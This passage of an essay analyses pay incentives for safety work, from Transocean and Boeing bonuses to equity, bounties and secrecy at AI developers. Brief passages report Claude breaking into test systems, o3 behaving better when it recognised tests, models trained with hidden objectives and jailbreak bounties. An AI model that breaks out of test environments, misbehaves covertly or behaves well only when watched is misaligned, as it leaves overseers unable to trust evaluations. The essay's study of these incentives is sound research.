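Because of the deaths, Transocean's pay committee overrode the formula and paid nothing for the injury rate. That cut the safety payment to 67.4% of target and the whole bonus to 44.8%. More than half of the bonus the executives received was for introducing new business software. Half the target bonus depended on cash flow, and that half paid nothing, presumably in large part because of the disaster, so the executives probably lost more through the company's finances than through its safety measures.

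The sums tied to safety were also small. At target, the chief executive, Steve Newman, would earn $225,000 a year for safety, about 3% of his $7.2 million package of salary, bonus and shares. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) put his actual bonus at $374,062. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses, about $250,000 in all, to a fund for the victims' families, according to SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011).

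This was the third year in a row that the committee had intervened. It paid nothing for safety in 2008 because of fatalities, and it cancelled the executives' entire bonus for 2009 after deaths in four operating regions. The Deepwater Horizon exploded within months. One accident can't show that the penalty had no effect, since the executives might have been less careful without it. But a company that overrides its formula every year is paying by judgement, as in the model of Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, and this committee did so only after people had died.

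### Microsoft and Boeing

In 2024, after several serious breaches of its own systems, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review. Reviews affect bonuses, but the company did not say how much this change would affect bonuses, according to GeekWire. The head of personnel told staff that the change was not a "check-the-box compliance exercise". Microsoft later reported that 50,000 employees had taken part in its security academy, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. By late 2025 Microsoft had dropped the companywide security priority from its reviews, according to a Verge report, reposted by Digitpatrox, that relied on unnamed sources.

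Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) shows that executive pay changed as well. A new security category counted for 10% of the cash bonus of the chief executive, Satya Nadella. At target, that was worth $750,000, or 1.25% of his $60 million in target pay. His stock award, worth $50 million at target, depended on revenue growth and shareholder returns, with no security measure.

Microsoft's board rated Nadella's security work at 140% of target. Its reasons included assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security programme, progress in hardening the company's systems, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These are mostly actions Microsoft took, and the board gave no count of breaches. That may have been reasonable, because the number of breaches depends partly on how hard attackers try. But an outsider can't tell whether a less careful company would also have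 scored 140%.

Nadella's cash bonus rose from $9.6 million to $10.3 million the following year, based on the figure in Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. His total pay fell to $90.6 million. In *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, Constantin (2026) attributes the fall to weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Within about two months, Boeing had rewritten its bonus plan to put far more weight on safety. Measures of safety and quality would now determine 60% of the annual bonus in the division that builds airliners, where financial results had previously determined 75%.

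Boeing's change is no easier to evaluate than BP's. That year the American aviation regulator limited how many 737s Boeing could build, the company replaced its chief executive, and a strike stopped most airliner production for seven weeks. All of these could have affected the quality of the aircraft, and Boeing had no similar factory still on the old bonus plan for comparison.

### When bonuses hide injuries

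Suppose an employer promises each of 20 workers $500 if nobody in the crew reports an injury this quarter. A worker who sprains his wrist can report it, which costs his colleagues a total of $9,500, or strap it up and say nothing. He gets the same bonus for hiding a sprain as for avoiding one, and hiding it is easier.

The US Government Accountability Office (2012) estimated in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting safety improvements. Several experts told the office that rewarding low injury rates could discourage reporting, but the office found little research that tested this.

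*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb et al., 2013) surveyed about 1,000 apprentices. Fewer than half said that workers on their site reported injuries all or most of the time. Reporting was about 50% less common where employers disciplined people who got hurt, but it had little association with safety bonuses.

The evidence that punishment suppresses injury reporting is better than the evidence that bonuses do. Surveys like this one can't settle the question, because sites with bonuses may differ from other sites in many ways and the carpenters were describing their own workplaces. But an employer who sees reported injuries fall after introducing a bonus can't tell whether fewer people got hurt.

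An AI developer would find this even harder, because a model's misconduct may exist only in a log that nobody has read, while a broken arm is hard to hide for long. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins by going back through its test runs. If its staff had stood to lose a bonus for each break-in, they would have had a good reason not to look.

### What could an AI developer measure?

Few companies tie executive pay to AI, and those that do mostly reward adopting it. Haggerty reports in *AI in Incentive Plans* that the consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed by public companies in 2026 and found 58 companies, or 2%, with AI in their executive incentives. Only 12% of the 58, about seven companies, had an explicit AI measure. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social measure with one for adopting AI, worth about 5% of the annual incentive. Among Haggerty's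 examples, the closest to a safety incentive is one executive's personal goals, which included setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks.

He warns that paying for deployment can reward a company for rolling out tools that nobody uses. Safety measures have similar weaknesses.

**Incident counts** come closest to measuring what the public cares about. But incidents are rare and depend on many people's work, and the count can fall because staff stop looking or because a manager decides that an event doesn't qualify. A developer could reduce the last problem by having someone outside the bonus scheme classify incidents. It could also pay staff to report them, although a large enough payment would produce many trivial reports.

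**Test scores** for safety can closely track general capability, even though they look more objective. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then calculated how closely results on popular safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, followed that score. Several followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On others, such as a test for knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models did worse.

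TruthfulQA scores tend to rise with capability, so a bonus for a higher score would pay the safety team whenever the company trained a more capable model. The company could instead pay only for the part of the score that capability doesn't predict. If models of a certain capability usually score 70 and the team gets theirs to 74, the team has earned 4 points. If next year's more capable model is expected to score 78 and scores 79, the raw score has risen by 5 points, but the team has earned only 1. The company would need enough comparable models to predict scores reliably, and it might have only a handful.

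Later work has produced better measures and revealed a new problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) separated honesty from knowledge by establishing what a model believed before pressing it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a bonus based on this test would not reward a team just for making its model larger. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that training OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly cut its rate of covert misconduct in tests from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model misbehaved less when it recognised a test, which probably explains part of the fall. A team paid on such a score would gain from using tests that the model could easily recognise.

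Paying for **flaws found** rewards the search itself, but the number depends on how flawed the model was to begin with. Ines could split one flaw into five reports. She could also arrange for a colleague on the training team to leave some easy flaws for her to find.

Completed evaluations are easy to count. Paying Ines by that count gives her no reason to hide bad news, since her bonus is the same whatever she finds, but it encourages her to choose quick tests. The measure works best for routine checks with a fixed procedure, provided somebody inspects a sample of them.

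A developer could also plant flaws for researchers to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. Because the developer knows the right answer, it can measure how well people searched and base their pay on it. Suppose it plants ten flaws a year, and Ines would find eight if she were careful and four if she hurried. At $5,000 per flaw found, she would earn $20,000 more a year by being careful.

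The same method would work for the engineer who seals off test machines. The company could occasionally leave a harmless connection open and see whether her checks catch it. This wouldn't prove that she would notice an unfamiliar kind of leak, and researchers may learn to hunt for planted flaws rather than real ones. But it would give the company evidence about her work before anything goes wrong, which an incident count can't do.

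### Bounties and prizes

AI developers already pay outsiders for finding individual flaws. The table lists the terms as of about mid-2026, from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer when it should refuse.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Reward | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | AI agents that cause material harm, for example by obeying an attacker's hidden instructions | Minimum $250 | The flaw must appear in at least half of attempts |
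| OpenAI, biology | One jailbreak that works on all five of its test questions | $25,000 | Approved applicants only; non-disclosure agreement; open for about three months |
| Anthropic | A new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | Up to $35,000 | Approved or invited applicants only; non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Harmful unauthorised actions, leaks of private data, theft of a model and similar flaws | Up to $20,000 | No reward for getting the model to produce forbidden content |

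The biology bounties solve the measurement problem because the company writes the questions in advance, so both sides can see whether a jailbreak has worked. Open-ended flaws take more judgement to assess, and the company that pays the reward also decides whether a flaw qualifies. OpenAI's safety programme began in July 2025 and had rewarded six flaws by the time of the essay, with an average payment of $250 over the most recent three months. Its models may have had few flaws that qualified, but OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. Nobody outside can therefore check, and skilled researchers may decide that the search isn't worth their time.

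*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes looking for safety vulnerabilities as comparatively slow and resource-intensive. A researcher who thinks she has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $1,250 on average, which pays for a day or two of skilled work.

Even without a bounty, many people look for jailbreaks and post them on social media for fun, which earns them a reputation. A researcher who signs a non-disclosure agreement may have to give up that audience, so the bounty has to compensate her for the lost reputation as well as her time. Similarly, Stern's biologists wanted higher salaries from employers that did not let them publish.

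Bounties also reward only certain kinds of safety work. They suit flaws that someone can demonstrate quickly. When a model has become slightly less honest in general, there is no specific flaw to demonstrate, and OpenAI's reproducibility rule excludes rare failures that could still be disastrous. Companies normally bar their own employees from claiming bounties, with good reason, since an employee could create a flaw or hide it until the reward went up.

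The essay proposes much larger rewards for the most serious discoveries, such as finding that a model could guide someone without expertise through making a biological weapon from start to finish. It also suggests that developers state the size of these rewards in their published safety policies. A large prize would attract people whom $250 does not, but the sponsor has to set the criteria for winning before anyone knows what a successful result will look like.

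The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from 2022, shows why it is difficult to tie pay to safety research. It offered up to $100,000 for the best example of a task on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000 and none won a first or second prize. Wei and colleagues later tested still larger models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* and found that performance recovered on six of the 11 winning tasks. The judges had applied their criteria properly, but these later tests changed what the winning results meant.

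### Paying later, and taking pay back

When harm appears late, an employer can delay payment. Suppose Ines tests a model for a company. The model has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year if she tests it carefully and a 6% chance if she tests it carelessly. Careful testing takes effort worth $10,000 to her today, and a dollar a year from now is worth $0.90 today. The company pays her a bonus only if no incident occurs.

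If the company waits one year, careful testing raises her chance of getting the bonus from 94% to 98%, and the bonus has to be about $278,000 to make the effort worthwhile. If it waits five years, careful testing raises her chance from 73% to 90%, and a bonus of about $100,000 is enough, even though she values each delayed dollar at 59 cents. The longer wait allows a much smaller bonus because careful and careless work have had more time to produce different results. Even $100,000 is a large bonus for $10,000 worth of effort, and it would have to be larger if other people's mistakes could also cause an incident.

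Deferred pay has an advantage over reputation for a researcher who expects AI systems to take over her job soon, because she will still want a $100,000 payment when nobody is hiring. But if she forfeits the money when her job ends, expecting a short career weakens this incentive too.

Transocean's filing shows that deferring pay worked in one case and failed in another. In early 2008 the company promised its executives shares that depended on its stock-market return over three years. After the disaster, that return was in the bottom quarter of its comparison group, and the executives received none of the shares. But Robert Long, who had run the company, retired at the end of February 2010, seven weeks before the explosion. When he left, the committee released all his stock options and ordinary restricted shares, so that part of his pay was no longer deferred.

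A clawback recovers money that the company has already paid. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to reclaim executives' incentive pay from the previous three years if it was based on accounts that the company later had to correct, even without proof of misconduct. But the rule covers only executives and only pay based on financial results, so a dangerous flaw discovered after a model's release wouldn't trigger it. To recover pay over such a flaw, a developer would have to write its own contract, define the harm, and perhaps sue a former employee who had spent the money, so withholding pay in the first place is simpler.

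Both methods can also discourage people from reporting flaws. If Ines realises in the third year that she missed a flaw, she could lose the $100,000 by telling the company, but might lose nothing for two more years if she stays silent. The contract should therefore let her keep the money if she reports the flaw before it causes harm, and require her to forfeit it if she knew and said nothing. She would then have a reason to keep checking her old work, although the company would have to establish what she knew and when.

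## How do AI developers reward safety staff today?

AI developers already delay much of their employees' pay by giving it as shares that vest over several years. This delay rewards employees for staying, but no developer is publicly known to make the shares depend on whether its models turned out to be safe.

### What Anthropic's shares depend on

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the most detailed public account of pay at an AI developer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its share awards are more conventional than its corporate form.

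Anthropic employees receive restricted stock units, each of which is a promise of one share if certain conditions are met. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, the employee has to keep working for Anthropic, for four years in most cases, and the registration of the listing had to take effect. The company classes the second condition as a performance condition, but it doesn't measure anyone's work and was the same for safety researchers and sales staff.

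Executives have similar terms. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million for 2025, including $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in share units and $4.03 million in options. The units vest in instalments from February 2026, and the options vested monthly during 2025. The company can reclaim pay after a financial restatement, but the reported terms include no similar power after a safety failure.

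The value of these awards has changed far more than any bonus would. Amodei's 2025 share units were worth $30.3 million at the end of that year and would be worth about $143 million at the listing price of $83 a share. He holds 245 million shares in total, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A one-cent change in the share price is therefore worth about $2.5 million to him, more than his current annual salary of $1.38 million. Christopher Olah, a co-founder known for interpretability research, holds about the same number of shares, within 1%. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, but the remaining 20% of Amodei's would be worth about $4 billion at the listing price.

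How much ordinary employees gain from their equity depends heavily on when they joined. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that options granted through 2023 let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents. A junior employee who joined early could therefore make more than a senior one who joined just before the listing. One firm estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each, and another estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested equity. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify them.

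Wealth on this scale probably also weakens career concerns. In Holmstrom's model, an extra dollar of future pay is always worth the same to the worker, but someone with $100 million has little reason to search harder for flaws to get a higher offer in three years. She may still care about the work itself or what other researchers think of her.

### What the other developers disclose

OpenAI's staff also receive much of their pay in equity. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That month OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The advertised terms did not include a safety-linked bonus.

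Anthropic's accounts don't give a comparable average. The company recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay for the first half of 2026, but according to NDTV Profit, this left out restricted stock units because the listing had not yet happened. Anthropic had yet to record a further $23.7 billion in expenses for those units. An equal split among the roughly 5,300 people who worked there in September would give each about $4.5 million, but the awards are not spread evenly.

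As of December 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appears to have published a rule that ties pay or promotion to safety. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta must disclose how they pay a few top executives, but not how they decide researchers' bonuses. Managers at these companies may give safety work a lot of weight in private performance reviews, in which case the incentive depends on their judgement and on employees' trust in it, as in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model.

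An employer's safety practices can be a reward. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and stands to benefit if people believe the claim. But some people would plausibly accept less money to work at a developer they consider careful, as the biologists Stern studied did for permission to publish. This gives the company a reason to look after its reputation for safety, but it doesn't give researchers who have already joined any extra reason to run a tedious test.

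### A finding that would delay a launch

Reporting a flaw can raise or lower the value of Ines's shares. Suppose she owns $2 million of them and finds a flaw shortly before a launch. If she reports it, the company will postpone the launch and lose 0.5% of its value, which costs her $10,000. If she says nothing, the flaw may cause a public incident that cuts the company's value by 10%, which would cost her $200,000.

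She gains financially by reporting the flaw if she thinks the chance of an incident is above 5%, and by keeping quiet if she thinks it is lower. But an incident would also harm people who own no shares. The table assumes that this harm is twice the shareholders' loss and that reporting the flaw removes the danger entirely.

| Chance of an incident if she says nothing | Average effect of reporting on her shares | Average net benefit to shareholders and the public, as a share of the company's value |
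|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$8,000 | −0.2% |
| 3% | −$4,000 | +0.4% |
| 10% | +$10,000 | +2.5% |

In the middle row, reporting the flaw is better for shareholders and the public combined, but her shares give Ines a financial reason to stay silent. This happens when the chance is between about 1.7% and 5%, and the range widens as the harm to outsiders grows. A catastrophe could do far more damage than the company is worth, but Ines can lose at most her $2 million.

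These sums, which may seem too small to change what a well-paid researcher does, grow with the size of the holding and the seriousness of the finding. If her evidence suggested that the company should stop releasing new models, and this cut its value by 30%, she would lose $600,000. An executive with $100 million in shares would lose $30 million. So the people with the most authority over a launch probably have the strongest financial reason to doubt her evidence.

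Employees who can sell their shares early have less incentive to report flaws. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and will let them sell up to another 35% after its 2026 results. If Ines sold 45% of her shares before the flaw came to light, an incident would cost her only $110,000, and she would gain by reporting the flaw only if the chance of an incident was above 9%.

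After those two opportunities, most Anthropic employees will have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They will then have to wait at least 30 days before selling, and many will have to wait at least 60. An employee who discovers a flaw therefore can't rush to sell before anyone else hears about it, so she keeps more of her financial interest in preventing an incident. She could still delay reporting the flaw until after a sale she had already scheduled, but this would save her only $1,000 on a $200,000 sale.

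Options can reward risk-taking in cases where shares don't. Suppose the share price is $83. It will stay there if the company waits, but launching now will move it to $103 or $63 with equal probability. A share is worth $83 on average either way. A new option to buy at $83 pays $20 if the launch goes well and nothing if it goes badly, so the holder gains $10 on average from launching and nothing from waiting. Most of Anthropic's existing options don't have this effect, because their average purchase price is only $2.91. Someone who can buy an $83 share for $2.91 loses almost as much as a shareholder when the price falls.

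### Should the people who judge risk hold shares?

One proposal is to pay risk evaluators, the staff who assess whether a new model is safe to build or release, in cash instead of equity. At present, they would lose money if they persuaded the company to stop. With a cash salary, Ines would no longer lose $10,000 by delaying a launch. She would also no longer lose $200,000 in an incident, so the case for cash depends on her having other reasons to look for flaws and report them.

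Critics reply that an evaluator's stake makes her warnings more credible. If Ines holds $2 million in shares and still says the launch should wait, her colleagues can see that she is acting against her financial interest. Defenders of cash answer that a company should decide in advance what evidence would stop a launch and then act on it, whatever it costs the person who found it. A good procedure would work that way, but companies may not have one, and a colleague's sacrifice may well sway a sceptical executive.

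Relying on sacrifice to make warnings convincing also discourages people from giving them. Suppose ten evaluators paid in equity each find a serious flaw, and the financial loss from reporting it keeps four of them quiet. The company then hears six warnings and is convinced by all of them. If all ten evaluators would have spoken up when paid in cash, cash is better if the company would have acted on seven of their warnings, but equity is better if it would have acted on only five. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the greater danger is that evaluators stay silent or that executives don't listen.

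Paying evaluators in the same way as engineers may also help evaluators to be heard. Engineers might see people on a different pay scheme as outsiders or rivals and resist their decisions, whereas ordinary shares make an evaluator part of the team. But being part of the team could also make her reluctant to disappoint colleagues who have worked for months towards a launch, and it is hard to get one effect without the other.

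Cost is a weaker objection to replacing shares with cash. If a developer gives 1,000 technical employees $600,000 of shares each per year, paying them all in cash instead would cost $600 million a year. If it did this only for 50 evaluators, the cost would be $30 million. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures from its prospectus reported on the blog thezvi.

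The evaluators might lose more. Someone who took $300,000 in cash instead of Anthropic shares at the end of 2025 would have given up shares worth $1.4 million at the listing price. Few people would take the job on those terms without a much higher salary. Those who did might be the people who care least about money, which could be an advantage in an evaluator, but the company would have fewer candidates.

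It is also hard to say who counts as an evaluator. The engineer who notices an odd result during training may know more about a danger than the person who signs the final report. If a company paid only the signer in cash, the engineer would still have a reason to ignore what she saw. Paying all technical staff in cash would remove that problem but cost much more. It would also let people change jobs within the company without changing pay schemes.

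Some proposals would tie pay directly to safety. One is a special kind of equity that pays out only if AI proves safe and greatly benefits the world, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened. Another is to pay evaluators nothing until their judgments turn out to be correct, and then give them a very large prize. Only people with other income could afford to take that job, and an evaluator who was short of money would be easier to pressure.

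Anthropic applies the argument for paying in cash rather than shares to some of the people who oversee it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will elect a majority of the board, is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". But under the company's new policy, outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in share units and $100,000 in cash, plus committee fees, so shares will make up about three-quarters of their basic pay. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. If they own no Anthropic shares, they avoid that conflict of interest without any change to how employees are paid, though their own employers may still want to keep Anthropic's goodwill.

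Charitable pledges are a partial alternative. Anthropic's employees will receive a special class of share that carries votes on a few matters but no right to profits. thezvi explains that the number of votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares an employee has pledged to charity. An employee who gives away half her shares has less to lose personally from a delay, but if she cares about the charity, she still wants the share price to be high when the charity sells.

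Paying an evaluator in cash instead of shares would not make her independent either, because she would still depend on the company for her job and promotion. Her reputation would provide more of her incentive, which works well only if the people whose opinions affect her career want to hear about flaws.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Vesting makes it expensive to resign over safety. An employee with 10,000 unvested share units worth $83 each would give up $830,000 by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, two months before the company's shares began trading.

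A resignation on those terms is good evidence that the person is sincere but weaker evidence that he is right, because other researchers saw much of the same work and stayed. Some may have disagreed with him, and others may have been waiting for their shares to vest. Outsiders can't tell these groups apart, and this drawback of unvested equity affects them rather than the company. Such departures may also leave a safety team with fewer of its most worried members.

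Coxon gave up money, but he made headlines around the world, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). On the day of the listing, he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Both probably improved his standing among people who want AI development to slow down, but companies that want employees to raise concerns privately may be less eager to hire him.

That split also affects people who stay. Nolan describes prominent figures in AI safety who once considered Anthropic an ally and now consider it a threat. One of them, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". The manager Fama describes has to impress one labour market, whereas a safety researcher at Anthropic has at least two audiences. Some people in the second, the wider AI safety community, may think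 less of her for working there, however good her research is.

### What the EU asks

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to an official standard for incentives at AI developers. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

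Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should promote a healthy risk culture. It lists as one sign of such a culture that the staff who assess risks have the incentives and independence to judge them without bias and to avoid excessive risk-taking. Other signs include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, anonymous surveys that check whether they do, and a ban on retaliation against people who raise concerns.

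The code doesn't call for a safety bonus or forbid paying evaluators in shares. A developer could argue that shares discourage recklessness because an accident would reduce their value, while a critic could say they bias evaluators. Since the code offers incentives only as an example of a healthy culture, a regulator would find it hard to object to a pay scheme on the basis of that example alone. A regulator could more easily check whether developers give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, which the code also calls for.

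### Moving people to safety work

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving more staff to safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, citing Amodei's essay, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that handle initial training, reinforcement learning, and running models for customers. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, which is about 2% of all its employees and a larger share of its technical staff.

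Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted these changes. Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models, and postponed the start of that training from November to January. He considers six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic avoids the problem of measuring safety work by reassigning staff. It can move an engineer from speeding up a model to working on its monitoring, and it doesn't need a verifiable measure of safety or an outside audience to do this.

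When an employee moves from capability work to safety, her shares vest at the same rate however carefully she does the new job. Her reputation may not help much either if she expects to return to her old team, because the managers who will decide her promotion there know her for capability work. Moving senior leaders to safety as well could help, because the people judging her would have more reason to notice whether she does the job well if they were responsible for safety themselves.

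The delay also changes the financial consequences of finding a flaw. Ines stood to lose $10,000 because her report would postpone a launch. If the company has set aside six weeks and her colleagues can fix the flaw in four, the report costs her nothing. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. A tester who looks for problems during those two weeks doesn't delay anyone unless she finds one that takes longer to fix.

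## What does secrecy do to a safety researcher's reputation?

Ines's reputation can motivate her only if other employers find out what she did. Much safety work is never shared outside the company, so outsiders judge her by a job title, a line in a report on a new model, or whatever a former colleague remembers. In Holmstrom's model, employers give less weight to noisy evidence like this.

Suppose Ines's career lasts two years, talent has a variance of 1 and her discount factor is 0.9. If the noise in her first result also has a variance of 1, employers give that result a weight of 1/2, and her reputational incentive is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. If secrecy raises the variance of the noise to 4, the weight falls to 1/5 and the incentive to 0.18. If the cost of effort is half its square, an effort of 0.45 produces 70% of the gain from efficient effort, and an effort of 0.18 produces about a third.

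A well-known researcher who moves into secret work loses even more of her incentive. After nine published results, employers would give a tenth published result a weight of 1/11, but a secret one only 1/41. Employers can already judge her well by her record, so a vague report about her latest project hardly changes their minds.

Secrecy also changes what Ines works on. Suppose she divides her year between an interpretability paper and private testing before a release. Both depend on the same talent, and doing more of one makes the other more tiring (*c* = 0.5, as before).

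| What outsiders see | Incentive on the paper | Incentive on testing | Effort on the paper | Effort on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results clearly (noise of 1 in each) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The paper clearly, the testing poorly (noise of 4) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

When the testing is secret, a researcher motivated only by reputation works just as hard in total but puts all her effort into the paper. Employers can learn less from her testing, so they rely more on the paper, which increases her incentive to write it. Her manager's instructions and her own concern about safety would keep her from abandoning the tests altogether.

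### When the employer knows more than its rivals

Ines's employer sees more of her work than its rivals do. Say her result is 2 units better than anyone expected. Her employer, with a noise variance of 1, raises its estimate of her talent by 1. Its rivals, with a noise variance of 4, raise theirs by 0.4 on average. Her employer only has to match what they would pay, so she gets a raise of 0.4 and her employer keeps the other 0.6.

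Rivals may offer even less than that, because they have to ask why her employer would let her go. Greenwald (1986), in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market*, applied the used-car argument to workers. Suppose four researchers would be worth $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million a year to any employer. Their current employer knows which is which, but rivals know only that the average is $2.5 million. If a rival offers everyone $2.5 million, the employer matches the offer for the best two and lets the others go. The rival then pays $2.5 million each for people worth $1.5 million on average. If it cuts its offer to $1.5 million, it gets only the weakest of the four. Offers settle at $1 million, so the employer has to pay each of them only that much.

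Rivals can afford to offer somewhat more if people also leave for reasons unrelated to their ability. If each of the three better researchers has a one-in-five chance of moving anyway, perhaps because a partner takes a job elsewhere, rivals can offer $1.75 million. All four researchers still earn the same, so none gains by being better.

It therefore matters whether rivals know why a researcher left. They are likely to be less suspicious of someone who lost her job because her whole team closed than of someone the company dismissed alone. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team working on the long-term risks of AI and reassigned some of the members, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. Even then, an outsider might have wondered how the company chose whom to reassign.

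Rivals can usually see when a worker is promoted. Waldman (1984), in *Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency*, showed that they can infer from this what her employer thinks of her, which makes promoting her expensive. Suppose Ines would produce $50,000 more a year as head of a testing team. If the new title would lead rivals to raise their offers by $100,000, her employer is better off not promoting her. So some people who deserve promotion don't get it, and pay depends more on the job than on the person's ability.

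*Job Discrimination, Market Forces, and the Invisibility Hypothesis* (Milgrom and Oster, 1987) divides able workers into those whose ability rival employers can already see and those whose ability is hidden. An employer has nothing to lose by promoting a visible worker, but promoting a hidden one would reveal her ability to rivals, so the employer can profit by keeping her in a junior job. Hidden workers then have less reason to acquire skills. Milgrom and Oster had in mind women and minorities whom employers' informal networks overlooked, but the argument also fits safety staff. An AI developer gains more by hiding someone who tests models in private than by holding back an interpretability researcher whose published work rivals can already read.

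These models may underestimate how hard people work. If outsiders see only a researcher's job title, winning that title is worth a lot, and people may work hard for it, much as students work for a pass mark. But a title reveals little about how someone earned it, and a change of title can be hard to interpret. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job focused on AI reasoning. The company said he would still work on core AI safety. An outsider couldn't tell from this whether OpenAI was pleased with his work on preparedness, disappointed with it, or needed him elsewhere.

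### Which safety work outsiders can see

Counts of published papers roughly show which researchers are visible. Besides the many papers on human feedback and interpretability, Delaney and colleagues found nine on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities. They found only one on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Their count stops in July 2024, so it omits later work such as Anthropic's on the model with a hidden goal.

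A lack of papers on a subject could mean that the companies weren't working on it, or that they were working on it in private. Delaney and colleagues suggest several reasons for not publishing. A method that makes models safer may also make them more capable, which would help competitors. Some work on making models robust against attack would show attackers what to try next. Interpretability research, by contrast, is relatively harmless to publish. Another reason is that writing a paper takes time.

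Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an AI model to pick out those on safety and reliability, and found 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes questions about models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

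Companies have a reason not to publish what they learn from customers. A paper showing that a product misleads patients could put off buyers and attract lawsuits, whereas a paper about a flaw in an experimental model does much less damage. Outsiders can't easily do this research themselves, because only the companies have the records of what their models did. A researcher who studies harm to real users may therefore make important findings that they can't show another employer.

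Company researchers who can publish are widely cited. After dividing each paper's credit among its authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues counted about 120,000 citations for 1,527 company papers on generative AI of every kind (78 per paper) and about 79,000 for 3,578 university papers (22 per paper). Company researchers have more computing power and better-known employers, so the difference doesn't measure their talent. But it suggests that the gap in recognition between published and secret work is wider at a developer than at a university.

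The count also leaves out system cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model. If Ines's testing were published, much of it would appear there.

Given these counts and the model, reputation should draw researchers towards interpretability, new training methods, and tests original enough for a paper. It should do little to draw them towards running routine checks, monitoring models in use, or isolating test machines. This is an inference from what gets published. Nobody appears to have measured how researchers at AI developers divide their time.

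### Rules on publishing and speaking

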